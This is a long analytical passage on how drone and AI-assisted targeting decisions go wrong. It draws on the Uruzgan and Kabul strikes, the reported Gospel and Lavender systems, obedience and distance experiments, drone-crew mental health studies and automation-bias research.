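| 05:38 | Two children at the SUV | Told the controller of "two possible children" |
| About 07:38 | Two possible children, 21 military-age males, no females | Passed on the count, then estimated "early teens" when the controller asked about age |
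| Soon afterwards | Agreed with the age, then revised the count | Reported only one adolescent |

Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011) reproduces an exchange in which the controller asked whether "children" meant teenagers or toddlers. The crew answered without consulting the screeners. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

The pilot told investigators that the crew said "possible" whenever they were unsure of something the screeners had reported. This is a reasonable way to express doubt, but the controller couldn't tell that the doubt was the crew's rather than that of the screeners, whose job was to examine the video. Besides making the report of children less certain, the same radio message changed the screeners' earlier "possible weapon" to a more specific "possible rifle".

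The screeners also contributed to the change. By 07:38 their own count included the word "possible", and they had accepted the older age. A sergeant who read the chat log to investigators insisted that the screeners had said "possible" all along, but the earlier messages he read out did not contain the word. Although the screeners were the most sceptical observers, they counted no females in a convoy that included women, whom the camera rarely showed.

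McHale concluded in his report that the term "military-age male" implied that all adult males were combatants, although it sounds like an estimate of sex and age. The controller thought it could apply to a boy as young as 13. McHale recommended banning the term, and General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO forces, agreed.

### Approaching or leaving?

Shortly before 07:00, two jets flew over and the convoy turned west, away from its route towards Khod. The ground commander and his controller suspected that it was flanking them, or going around to attack from the side. At about 07:10 the chief screener wrote that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area, and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The crew never passed on her assessment. The pilot later argued that treating the convoy as a threat was the "conservative" choice because it protected the soldiers on the ground.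 That reasoning holds for a warning that only makes troops take cover, but here the warning helped to justify an attack.

The display seems to have mattered as well. The screeners, who were plotting the convoy on a digital map, realised that it was moving away from Khod, as did staff in Kandahar, who had maps beside the video. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the next headquarters up, watched the video without consulting a map. He thought the vehicles were getting closer and telephoned Kandahar to press for a strike. An icon in the corner of the video showed the direction of travel, but he told investigators that he had missed it. The investigators measured the convoy at about 5.5 kilometres from Khod when the crews first saw it and about 15 when the helicopters hit it.

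A map alone would not have settled the matter, because the drone crew studied the terrain closely and kept finding roads the convoy could still take to turn back. The screeners hadn't spent the night listening to a frightened ground team on the radio, and that distance may have helped them as much as their map did.

The helicopter crews received the most alarming version. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, but the request reached them as an emergency. On the way, their commander reported trucks "with heavy weapons" and 35 to 50 Taliban moving on American positions, although the drone crew had looked for a mortar and found none.

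Meanwhile, a military lawyer in Kandahar watched the drone video and saw no sign of hostile intent. His commander decided to have helicopters stop and search the convoy, but the ground commander did not know about this plan and sent his own helicopters to attack. The crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women and children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010).

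The official findings blamed the drone crew, who "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force, and the command posts, which failed to analyse the situation. The video's narrow view best explains why nobody counted the women. Prior belief better explains why a prayer looked sinister, and poor communication better explains why the lawyer's opinion and the screeners' warning never reached the man who ordered the strike. A sharper picture might have helped with counting the women, but it would have done little about prior belief or poor communication.

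The belief had some basis. Taliban fighters were talking by radio about gathering to attack, and the Special Forces team had been ambushed on an earlier mission. But the team couldn't tell where the radio messages came from. The commander told investigators that the vehicles made a movement that matched each transmission. With hours of chatter and a convoy that kept stopping and starting, some matches would occur by chance.

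### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021 a suicide bomber killed 13 American troops and more than 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later an American strike cell in Qatar, trying to prevent another attack, mistook an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, for a threat and followed him as he drove around the city, according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*. US forces believed his white Toyota Corolla was the car described in intelligence about an imminent attack, The Post Millennial reports.

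The cell watched Ahmadi for eight hours and made what Air & Space Forces Magazine called a series of assumptions before it launched a missile. The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. Three of the children were two or three years old, according to CIVIC, a group that campaigns to protect civilians in war.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved in the strike, and found no violation of the law of war. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* (Kaufman and Liebermann) quotes him explaining the strike as a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. He did not disclose the specific intelligence (The Intercept, 2021), so outsiders can't check each assumption behind the strike.

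Eight hours of video could make an error worse. An aid worker's day includes driving across a city, stopping at buildings and meeting people, but a bomber might do the same. Suppose the analysts start with even odds that the driver is a bomber, then see five such acts. If each act is equally likely from a bomber and an aid worker, the odds should stay even. If the analysts wrongly treat each act as twice as likely from a bomber, they double the odds five times and reach 32 to 1, or about 97 percent, even though the acts gave them no evidence either way.

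In this account, the later acts seem worth counting mainly because of the original match with the Corolla. An analyst who saw the same footage without knowing about the match might notice only a man running errands. That analyst could also overlook a real attack, so the intelligence can't simply be withheld from everyone.

Said's team found evidence of a child in video from two minutes before the launch, but he told reporters that the analysts could easily have missed it (The Washington Times, 2021). The interface was part of the problem, since a small figure can appear briefly on a live picture without anything drawing attention to it. Time was also a problem, because Said's team had the same data as the strike cell (Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021)), but weeks rather than hours to study it (Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes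 Before Kabul Drone Strike*). His investigators also had the advantage of already knowing that children had been there.

Because people made the decisive inferences in both strikes, critics who blame an AI system for killing civilians should compare it with crews like these rather than with perfect judgement. Software might have helped in Uruzgan by showing the ground commander the screeners' original messages. But it could also have stored "tactical movement" as a fact about the convoy, like the mistaken F-14 label on the Vincennes.

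### Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army has used software to draw such inferences about large numbers of people and buildings. Much of what is publicly known comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed unnamed Israeli sources after the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Nadibaidze and colleagues compare their reports with the army's statements.

Gospel reportedly marks buildings and Lavender marks people. A third system, Where's Daddy, reportedly tracks whether people on the target lists have entered their homes, apparently by locating their phones. In 2021, Gospel was already producing recommendations for military intelligence researchers, who passed targets to the air force. The army said it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the 2023 war. An Israeli colonel said AI had for the first time let staff assemble new targets faster than forces could strike them.

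Lavender is the clearer example of a score used in place of an observation. It reportedly processes surveillance data on Gaza's 2.3 million inhabitants and rates each person from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or in Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The model was trained on the records of known members and gives higher scores to people with similar records. A relative who often phones a fighter, or a shopkeeper who serves several, could therefore score highly without belonging to either group, although no public evidence shows how often this happened.

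According to +972's sources, intelligence staff checked a sample of Lavender's list by hand during the first two weeks of the war. When the sample appeared to be 90 percent accurate, they stopped checking and treated the list as something close to an order. Personnel reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. In earlier operations, staff had verified that a proposed human target was a senior operative and cross-checked his address.

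Checking a target's sex can reveal that a woman was listed by mistake, but not that a man has nothing to do with Hamas. Like the term "military-age male" in Uruzgan, the check replaces the harder question of whether the person is a fighter with an easily observed fact.

### The dispute over the review

The army rejects this description. In a June 2024 statement, it called Gospel and Lavender "merely tools" that help analysts cross-reference existing intelligence, and said that human analysts always identify the targets. It has also said that intelligence researchers receive Gospel's recommendations and that operational and legal teams examine them further. But one of +972's sources said that officers worked through a checklist without time to look closely at a target, and that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

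The two accounts are partly compatible. An army can require an analyst to identify every target and still have analysts who spend 20 seconds confirming a name. A source may accurately describe one unit in the first weeks of a war, while a spokesperson accurately describes the written procedure. Neither account is enough to establish how long a typical review took, because the sources are anonymous and the army has an interest in defending its conduct.

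Later analysis has questioned whether Lavender was built to choose targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite Christopher Elliott, who tried to reconcile the accounts in April 2024. In the reading they report, Lavender was meant to be a repository where analysts could look up persons of interest, but the army may have used it in practice to validate them as targets. If so, we can learn little about the system's safety from its original design, because a score of 87 that is harmless as a reason to open someone's file becomes dangerous when analysts treat it as a reason to stop checking.

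The review may also have varied between officers. *Black Box Warfare* found in an experiment that Israeli personnel were wary of machine-sourced targets, but that result can't establish what officers did under pressure in late 2023.

The reported number of targets explains why a short check would be tempting. The Guardian reported in April 2024 that Israel had used AI to identify 37,000 targets. One person spending 20 seconds on each could review them all in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, while spending 20 minutes on each would take more than 12,000 hours.

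### What a 10 percent error rate means

If 37,000 people were on the list and 10 percent were there by mistake, the list wrongly included 3,700 people, though both the size of the list and the error rate are uncertain.

The first uncertainty is what "90 percent accurate" means. The calculation assumes that nine in ten people on the list belonged there, but accuracy can also mean the share of the whole population that a model classifies correctly. By that second measure, a model that was 90 percent accurate would misclassify 230,000 of 2.3 million people. If 37,000 of them were real fighters, a model that flagged nobody would be 98.4 percent accurate. A check of names taken from the list fits the first meaning better.

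The sample size is also not public. If staff had checked 200 randomly chosen names and found 20 mistakes, the usual margin of error would put the number of people wrongly listed between about 2,200 and 5,200. If they had chosen the names that were easiest to verify, the true number could be even higher. Someone also had to decide what counted as a correct match, and the total would depend on whether, for example, a police officer paid by the Hamas government counted as one.

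An average also hides differences in accuracy between names. Suppose that 98 percent of the 20,000 people with the highest scores were fighters. If the whole list was 90 percent right, about 19 percent of the other 17,000 names would be mistakes, accounting for 3,300 of the 3,700 errors. Staff who stopped checking because of the 90 percent figure would have missed the chance to check the lower-scoring names most carefully, where errors were most common.

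None of this shows how many people died because of Lavender's errors. The army may never have attacked many of the people on the list, and some of those it did attack may have survived. Reviewers may also have removed some names before a strike. But the 3,700 figure includes only people listed by mistake, not the people near anyone on the list. If the army used phone locations to strike men once they had gone home, a correct identification could still have led to the deaths of their families. Estimating the number of deaths would require a record of which listed people the army attacked, what other intelligence it had on each of them, and who else was in the building.

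## Does distance make it easier to kill?

People who help to kill can be distant from their target in three ways. Physical distance is how many kilometres away they are, sensory distance is how little they see and hear of the target, and causal distance is how many steps and people lie between their own act and the death. An officer who approves a name on a list and a drone pilot who watches a man's house for weeks may be equally far away in kilometres, but the pilot sees much more of the target. The table gives typical cases.

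| | Physical distance | What the person sees and hears | Part in the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with a rifle | Up to a few hundred metres | The target, directly | Pulls the trigger |
| Pilot of a manned bomber | Several kilometres | The target area, briefly | Releases the weapon |
| Drone crew | Often thousands of kilometres | Close, silent video before and after the strike | Fires and guides the missile |
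| Officer approving a target | Anything from a few kilometres to thousands | An icon, a label, a score, perhaps a photograph | Gives permission for others to act |

The weapon and its communications links determine physical distance. The interface mainly controls sensory distance, by showing the operator video, a still image or a dot. It also affects causal distance, since software can divide a strike among many people or let one person carry out several steps.

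Sensory distance can hide facts from an operator, such as the presence of a child in a courtyard. It can also leave the operator aware of the child but unmoved, as when the child appears only as a "1" in a collateral damage estimate. The argument that distance makes killing easier is mostly about this second effect.

### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962, the psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how far ordinary people would go in hurting someone when ordered to. An experimenter told each participant to give a "learner" an electric shock for every mistake on a memory test, increasing in steps up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment. For *Meta-Milgram* (2014), Haslam, Loughnan and Perry checked the results against his handwritten data sheets.

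| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, no cries | 26 of 40 (65 percent) |
| Learner in the next room, audible cries | 25 of 40 (62.5 percent) |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 (40 percent) |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30 percent) |
| Participant reads the questions while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 (92.5 percent) |

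In Milgram's obedience experiments, only one fewer participant obeyed when participants could hear the learner scream. Obedience fell further when the learner sat in the same room, but this reduced physical and sensory distance together, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered.

Cummings cites Milgram to argue that remote weapons could change behaviour. She writes that 70 percent of participants refused when they could see the learner, compared with 35 percent when he was out of sight. The 70 percent comes from the version in which participants had to touch him. When he was only in the same room, 60 percent refused. This matters for remote weapons because a screen lets an operator see a person but not touch them.

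The version with causal distance had the highest obedience in the table, at 92.5 percent, but participants in it also sat beside a supposed fellow volunteer who gave the shocks. In another version, two such volunteers urged participants to keep giving the shocks themselves, and 29 of 40 (72.5 percent) went to the maximum. The fellow volunteer's presence could therefore explain part of the 92.5 percent, though probably not all of it. Across 21 versions with 740 participants, Haslam and colleagues found that being closer to the learner and taking a direct part in the shocks were each associated with less obedience, after adjusting for the other features.

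They also warn that many participants seem to have doubted the set-up and that the experimenter often departed from his script. If people found the shocks harder to believe when the learner was out of sight, the results would exaggerate the effect of distance.

In Milgram's experiments, orders mattered at least as much as distance. When participants could choose the shock level themselves, only 1 of 40 went to the maximum, although the learner was in the next room. When the experimenter left and gave his instructions by recording, 15 of 40 did. A military network can keep the victim far away while putting the commander's voice in the operator's headset, and Milgram's results suggest that both would increase obedience.

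More recent experiments with real shocks also point to the effect of orders. Emilie Caspar reports in *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021) that only 27 of about 800 volunteers disobeyed her instructions. Her team found that people who obeyed orders to shock someone felt less responsibility, guilt and empathy than people who chose freely.

### Grossman and the soldiers who did not fire

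Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer and psychologist, made the best-known military version of the argument in *On Killing* (1995). He placed kinds of combat on a scale, from hand-to-hand fighting through pistols and rifles to bombing and artillery, and argued that resistance to killing falls as range increases. According to Cummings, Grossman reports significant numbers of refusals in hand-to-hand combat but virtually none among people firing from far away. He also writes that television screens and thermal sights create a "mechanical distance", which he calls Nintendo warfare.

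Part of Grossman's evidence for a natural resistance to killing came from the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall. In 1947, Marshall wrote that no more than 15 to 25 percent of American infantrymen had fired their weapons in a typical battle of the Second World War. The historian Roger Spiller argued in 1988 that Marshall had never systematically collected the data for this figure, and many historians now distrust it.

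Even an accurate figure would not show why the soldiers didn't fire. A rifleman might see no target, or might worry that firing would reveal his position. Artillery crews are usually safe from rifle fire and seldom see the people they hit, so a difference in firing rates between them and infantry could reflect fear as well as empathy. Grossman's scale remains plausible, but firing rates can't be used as evidence for it.

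### Insects and blurred faces

Researchers can't ask volunteers to kill a person, so some have used insects. Abraham Rutchick and colleagues described two such experiments in *Technologically Facilitated Remoteness Increases Killing Behavior* (2017). Participants operated a machine that they believed killed ladybirds, and those who operated it remotely tried to kill more than those in the same room as the machine.

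These experiments measured what people did, so they are more relevant to decisions than studies of how people feel afterwards. But most people are only weakly reluctant to kill an insect, and the participants had no enemy to face, legal rules to follow or colleagues to protect. The result supports Grossman's claim that distance makes killing easier, but it can't be used to estimate how much a screen would affect an officer.

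Experiments with money isolate sensory distance better. Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes three experiments by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, in which participants divided a sum with a partner who had no say. They saw their partner's face either clearly or blurred, in a photograph or on a live video call, and kept more for themselves when the face was blurred.

The blur did not change the distance between the two people or the consequences of the choice, which shows that a display setting alone can make people treat someone worse. But approving a strike is very different from keeping extra money, and an officer has to justify the decision to others.

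### Bandura's moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura studied how people with ordinary moral standards suspend them to do harm, a process he called moral disengagement. *Disengaging morality from robotic war* (Bandura, 2017) applies eight mechanisms of moral disengagement to drone strikes. People can justify the harm with a worthy purpose, compare it with something worse or describe it in euphemisms. They can pass responsibility to superiors or spread it across a group. They can also ignore or minimise the effects, and dehumanise or blame the victims.

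Several of these mechanisms may have counterparts in targeting software. A column called "in execution" is a euphemism, and access controls that limit each person to one column spread responsibility across several people. A dot on a map shows nothing human about the target. An interface could encourage these mechanisms even if nobody designed it to.

Bandura applies his theory to drones but doesn't test it on drone crews. He cites their slang, such as "touchdowns" and "jackpots" for successful strikes, as evidence that language hides the killing. The slang could also result from distress, since people in grim jobs often joke about them. Weaknesses in earlier research had similarly left the causal role of dehumanisation uncertain, so Webber (2014) used an insect-killing task to study it in *The Role of Target "Humanness" on Killing*.

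### Cummings's moral buffer

Cummings extends Bandura's work on moral disengagement to equipment. She describes a "moral buffer" as an artefact or process, such as an interface or an automated recommendation, that adds ambiguity about who is responsible and so makes moral disengagement easier. She identifies several features that could create such a buffer.

As an example of remoteness, Cummings cites missiles that can hit targets more than 1,000 miles away. An operator who redirects one in flight knows that people may die but sees only the display.

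When a system does a lot without being told and gives little feedback, users can start to treat it as an agent. Airline pilots, for example, ask "What is it doing?" about their flight computers. An officer who thinks of targeting software this way may feel that the software made the choice.

A decision aid can seem to have more authority than its designers intended. Cummings gives the example of APACHE, a hospital system that predicts when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors only to consult it, but if its advice is usually right, busy doctors may come to treat that advice as the decision and feel that the computer switched off the life support.

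A military mission-planning tool used a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. Cummings argues that this could detach planners from the deaths they were planning and make the work feel like a game.

She offers little direct evidence for these effects. She cites interviews in which 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, but blaming a computer after a mistake doesn't prove that someone took less care beforehand. Her missile experiments measured speed and accuracy, not responsibility, and she reports no test of the dog. Removing the dog would have no downside, but there is no evidence that it would make planners more careful.

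She suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision, because people tend to feel less responsible in a group. But she also thinks the computer may become another member of the group, to which people can pass responsibility. If so, shrinking a targeting cell that uses a system such as Maven wouldn't necessarily make the remaining members feel more responsible.

### What drone crews see

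Drone crews are the hardest case for the theory because they are far from their targets but see them in detail. Lee (2017), in *Drone crews and moral engagement*, replied to Bandura after studying British crews who flew Reaper drones against Islamic State. He watched strikes live and interviewed 72 members of the Reaper community.

Lee argues that high-definition video makes drone crews more involved in what happens. One pilot told him that a crew might watch a man for weeks, learning when he ate and seeing him play with his children. After the strike the drone stayed overhead, and the crew watched the family receive the body.

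Lee also reports that British crews regularly refused shots that might have killed civilians. Sometimes this meant leaving friendly soldiers under sniper fire while the crew watched. Most of the evidence about crews concerns their feelings, so these reports of their decisions are important. However, the crews were under strict instructions to avoid any civilian casualties. The video let them see when that rule applied, but Lee's account can't establish that sympathy would have stopped them without the rule. He also doesn't say how many shots the crews refused or how many they took.

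Bandura had already accepted that crews see the carnage and that images of dead women and children haunted some of them. In a further reply, *Moral disengagement revisited* (2017), he explained that people can be morally engaged in a mission while disengaging from the lethal acts it requires. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a crew's deep concern for protecting soldiers could count as either moral engagement or the moral justification that makes killing easier.

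Watching people closely doesn't guarantee sympathy either. The Predator crew in Uruzgan followed a convoy of families for hours and took their prayers as a sign that they were Taliban. Lee's pilot, too, was watching someone already named as a target. Whether more video makes a person seem more human or more suspicious depends partly on what the operator has been told about them.

First-hand accounts are also scarce. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, a US Air University article, found only three book-length personal accounts of being a Predator pilot, almost two decades after the drone's first armed mission. The article also warns against generalising about crews.

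*Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, an article on human control, questions whether having a person release a weapon from 4,000 miles away means much. Lee's evidence suggests that physical distance is a poor guide to how easy it is to kill, because the crews he describes could see far more of the people they killed than a bomber pilot passing overhead could.

### Post-traumatic stress and burnout

If distance protected people emotionally, we might expect drone crews to have few psychological problems. Jean Otto, an epidemiologist, thought drone pilots would have more problems than other pilots because of the unusual pressures of the job, according to Kelly in *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*. She and Bryant Webber compared the two groups' medical records and found no significant difference, Psychiatric News (2013) reports.

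Two larger studies looked at post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), whose symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance and constant alertness after a traumatic event. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed US Air Force crews anonymously. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used enlisted soldiers' records from 2012 to 2014.

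| Study | Drone personnel | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber | 709 Air Force pilots, 2003–2011 | 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft | No significant difference in diagnoses, including PTSD, depression and anxiety |
| Chappelle and colleagues | 1,084 Air Force pilots, sensor operators and intelligence coordinators | Published rates for troops returning from deployment | 4.3 percent met PTSD symptom criteria, against 10 to 18 percent |
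| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 Army drone operators | About 675,700 other enlisted soldiers | 3.26 percent had a PTSD diagnosis, against 6.87 percent |

After Nelson and colleagues also adjusted for age, time since combat and other differences, the drone operators' risk of a new diagnosis was 34 percent lower than that of other soldiers. But many Army operators may never have fired a missile, since much of their work is surveillance.

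The PTSD rate among drone operators depends heavily on how researchers count cases. Fewer than 1 percent of Air Force drone operators had a PTSD diagnosis in their medical records, while 4.3 percent reported enough symptoms in the anonymous survey to count as cases. Records miss people who don't seek help, and a questionnaire can include people whom a clinician wouldn't diagnose. About half of the crews invited to the survey didn't answer, and their rate could be higher or lower. Army drone operators were 35 percent less likely than other soldiers to be screened for PTSD, and among those screened, the two groups' adjusted symptom scores did not differ significantly.

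Errors can also spread through this literature. In *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, Xue, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that Nelson's study found a PTSD rate of 8.2 percent, more than twice the rate it reports. They also write that crews who carry out strikes have more guilt and moral distress than crews who only watch. This is plausible, but Nelson's study, one of the sources they cite, does not compare the two because it treats all drone operators as a single group.

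Burnout seems more common than PTSD. Chappelle and colleagues describe an earlier survey of 296 Air Force drone operators, in which 14 to 26 percent reported high exhaustion and 7 to 17 percent reported high cynicism about their work. They give no comparable figures for other military jobs, so these percentages can't show that remote killing caused the burnout. Distress was also fairly common. Nelson and colleagues cite a survey in which 10.7 percent of Air Force drone operators reported high distress.

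The Air Force attributed such distress to workload, but Bandura thought that seeing the victims was a more likely cause. In the 2014 survey, operators who worked more than 50 hours a week or had spent over two years at their station were more likely to meet the criteria for PTSD. That finding fits both explanations, because operators who work longer hours get more tired and also see more violent video.

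### Moral injury

PTSD may be the wrong measure for someone whose own life was never in danger. Researchers use the term moral injury for lasting guilt, shame, anger or loss of meaning after events that violate a person's deepest moral beliefs. *The therapeutic role of self-transcendence in moral injury recovery* distinguishes moral injury from PTSD, which centres on fear in response to a threat to life, though the two often occur together.

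The concept of moral injury has changed since the psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced it. *Moral injury research at a crossroads* explains that early work focused on betrayal and broken expectations between people. An influential 2009 paper added violence that a person commits or witnesses, and shifted attention to the damage within the individual. A drone pilot could therefore suffer moral injury from firing a missile, watching someone else's strike, or learning that a superior had lied about the target.

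Enemark argues in *Drones, Risk, and Moral Injury* that the ethics of drone violence should include what killing does to the operator as a moral agent. This gives armed forces a reason to care about crews even if every strike is lawful. However, this is a claim about the harm of killing, not evidence about whether crews kill less readily.

Holding fire can also cause moral injury. *Risk Factors for Moral Injury Among Canadian Armed Forces Personnel* analysed a 2018 survey of 2,941 people. Among those who had deployed, the stressful experiences that most strongly predicted moral injury were feeling responsible for an ally's death and being unable to respond to a threat. Lee's crews faced something similar when they refused a shot and watched friendly soldiers under attack.

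### Suffering afterwards and restraint beforehand

None of these health studies recorded whether an operator fired or held fire in a particular case. One drone pilot might fire at a house, later see children's bodies in the rubble and suffer for years. Another might spare a sniper because a child is nearby, watch the sniper kill a soldier and suffer just as much. A health survey would group these two pilots together, although they made opposite decisions. It would also not record the restraint of a third pilot who held fire after realising the target was a mistake, and who sleeps well.

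Suffering might make a pilot more careful with the next target, make them numb, or lead them to leave the job. The rates of PTSD and burnout can't show which of these is most common.

High distress among drone crews counts against the claim that a screen turns killing into a game for everyone, but low distress would not prove it, since people may also feel little distress after a careful decision they believe was justified. To test whether sensory distance affects restraint, researchers would need to give operators the same cases, with some lawful targets and some mistaken ones, and vary only what the screen shows. One group might read "two children present", while another also saw a picture of the children. The picture would have improved judgement only if the group that saw it refused more of the mistaken strikes but no more of the lawful ones.

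### Intelligence and targeting staff

The staff closest to drone crews are the analysts who watch the same video. The Associated Press (2013) described analysts at Langley Air Force Base in Virginia who reviewed explosions and their aftermath over and over, while the crew might see a strike only once. Military psychologist Alan Ogle said in NPR's *The Warfare May Be Remote But The Trauma Is Real* (2017) that analysts went "from combat to cul-de-sac" in a 10- or 15-minute drive home.

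In *Remote Exposure to Traumatic Events and PTSD Symptoms*, Kelley, Bravo and colleagues examined whether morally injurious experiences altered the link between remote exposure to traumatic events and PTSD symptoms in Air Force intelligence personnel. A US defence law has since ordered the Pentagon to study the mental health of personnel involved in drone combat, according to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026). DefenseScoop (2025) reports that the study would include analysts as well as operators, and would measure burnout and moral injury.

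These analysts still differ from an officer who approves targets on a workbench without having watched the person at home. A drone crew may keep watching as a family finds the body, while the officer may see only a short entry on the result, like the one in Maven's public demonstration.

Lee's reply to Bandura depends on video that the officer may never watch, so it has limited force in the officer's case. The officer is closer to the participant in Milgram's experiments who read the questions while someone else gave the shocks. The comparison is imperfect, because that participant followed orders, whereas the officer has authority to refuse and a duty to assess the target. Responsibility for the final decision could make an officer more careful, even with only an icon to look at.

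The health studies can't settle this because they cover people who fly drones or watch their video, not the lawyers, weaponeers and commanders who work from a target's file. Some command posts also have live video. In Uruzgan, a lawyer and a colonel watched the drone's feed and reached opposite conclusions. Giving an approving officer the drone feed would reduce sensory distance, but the officer could still see a threat where there was none.

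## What happens to review when strikes become fast and routine?

The American officers who watched the convoy in Uruzgan had hours to argue about three vehicles. In a large air campaign, a reviewer may open many similar target files in a row, most of them valid. This repetition can change how carefully the reviewer checks each file. The evidence comes mainly from baggage screening, aviation and medicine, so it shows the direction of the effect more reliably than its size in a targeting cell.

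### When mistakes are rare

Attention declines with time on a task. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had servicemen watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom occur. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their last answer, so many of the misses may have been hasty key presses. Wolfe's group later found that people still missed some kinds of rare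 target when they could correct themselves.

A reviewer of proposed strikes looks for occasional mistakes in a mostly correct list. If Wolfe's rates applied, a reviewer would approve 16 mistakes from a list of 1,000 targets that contained 100, and 3 from a list of the same length that contained 10. The second list would still lead to fewer wrong strikes, but the reviewer would catch only 70 percent of its mistakes, compared with 84 percent in the first. An armed force therefore can't assume that human review will stay equally effective as its software improves.

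### After a run of good advice

Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested how people monitor automation that is usually right. Volunteers flew a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engines and sometimes missed a fault. The volunteers caught about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 82 percent when its reliability varied. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the engines caught nearly all of the failures. A reviewer who is also answering messages and preparing a briefing is more like the volunteers who were also flying.

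Checking less after a long run of good advice is partly reasonable, because each check takes time and finds nothing wrong. But after 200 correct recommendations in a row, the error rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, by a common statistical rule of thumb (3 divided by 200). That would mean 15 mistakes across 1,000 targets. Operators may not even know that the 200 were correct, only that nobody complained, because nobody may ever find out who was in a building.

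### Errors that remain when the software is gone

Switching the software off doesn't necessarily restore independent judgement. In *Humans Inherit Artificial Intelligence Biases* (2023), Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute had volunteers classify images of tissue in a simulated medical task. Some had help from an AI that consistently got one kind of image wrong. When these volunteers later worked alone, they kept making the AI's mistakes.

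They were new to the task, so they may have treated the advice as a lesson in how to do it. An experienced imagery analyst might resist such advice, but a recruit who learns the job beside a model that labels water tankers as missile launchers has no earlier habits to rely on. If the recruit later agrees with the model, that may look like independent confirmation.

People can also lose skills they already had. A 2025 study led by Krzysztof Budzyń, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after they introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

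Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) found that when airline pilots flew a simulator with the automation switched off, their skill at controlling the aircraft had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. If analysts lose skills in the same way, they may still operate the software fluently but become worse at noticing that a target makes no sense.

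### Many reviewers and one record

A long approval chain can offer less protection when everyone in it relies on the same information. Suppose five people each catch half of all mistakes. If they work independently, only about 3 percent of mistakes get past all five (0.5⁵). If all five rely on the same wrong database entry, half of the mistakes may get through.

Each person may also do less because others are there. In an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), 85 percent of students reported an apparent seizure when they thought they were the only listener, and 31 percent did when they thought four others could hear. The experiment involved an emergency among strangers, whereas a military lawyer has a defined duty. In a closer test, *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Linda Skitka and colleagues compared two-person crews with people working alone on simulated flight tasks. The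 crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated advice and to miss events that the automation failed to report.

Output quotas, like those one of +972's Israeli sources described, give reviewers another reason to approve targets. Checks as short as the 20 seconds reported for Lavender's names would help reviewers meet such a quota. Whitworth's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour favours approval less, because it also counts decisions to dismiss a target.

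In an extreme case of rewarding a count, the Colombian army offered soldiers incentives for killing guerrillas, and some murdered civilians and presented them as guerrillas. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues (2020) found more of these murders in areas where colonels, who had stronger promotion incentives than generals, led the brigades. These were deliberate crimes, so we can't use them to predict what an honest reviewer would do under pressure, but they show that a rising count of enemy losses can include civilians.

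### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, partly thanks to AI, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026).

One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have 86 seconds for each. Twenty people working in parallel around the clock would have about 29 minutes for each target, but staffing those 20 positions would take 60 people on eight-hour shifts. If an imagery specialist, a weaponeer, a lawyer and a commander all had to review every target, splitting the 29 minutes equally would give each of them about seven. A single commander who had to approve all 1,000 would again have only 86 seconds for each, however many staff had prepared the files.

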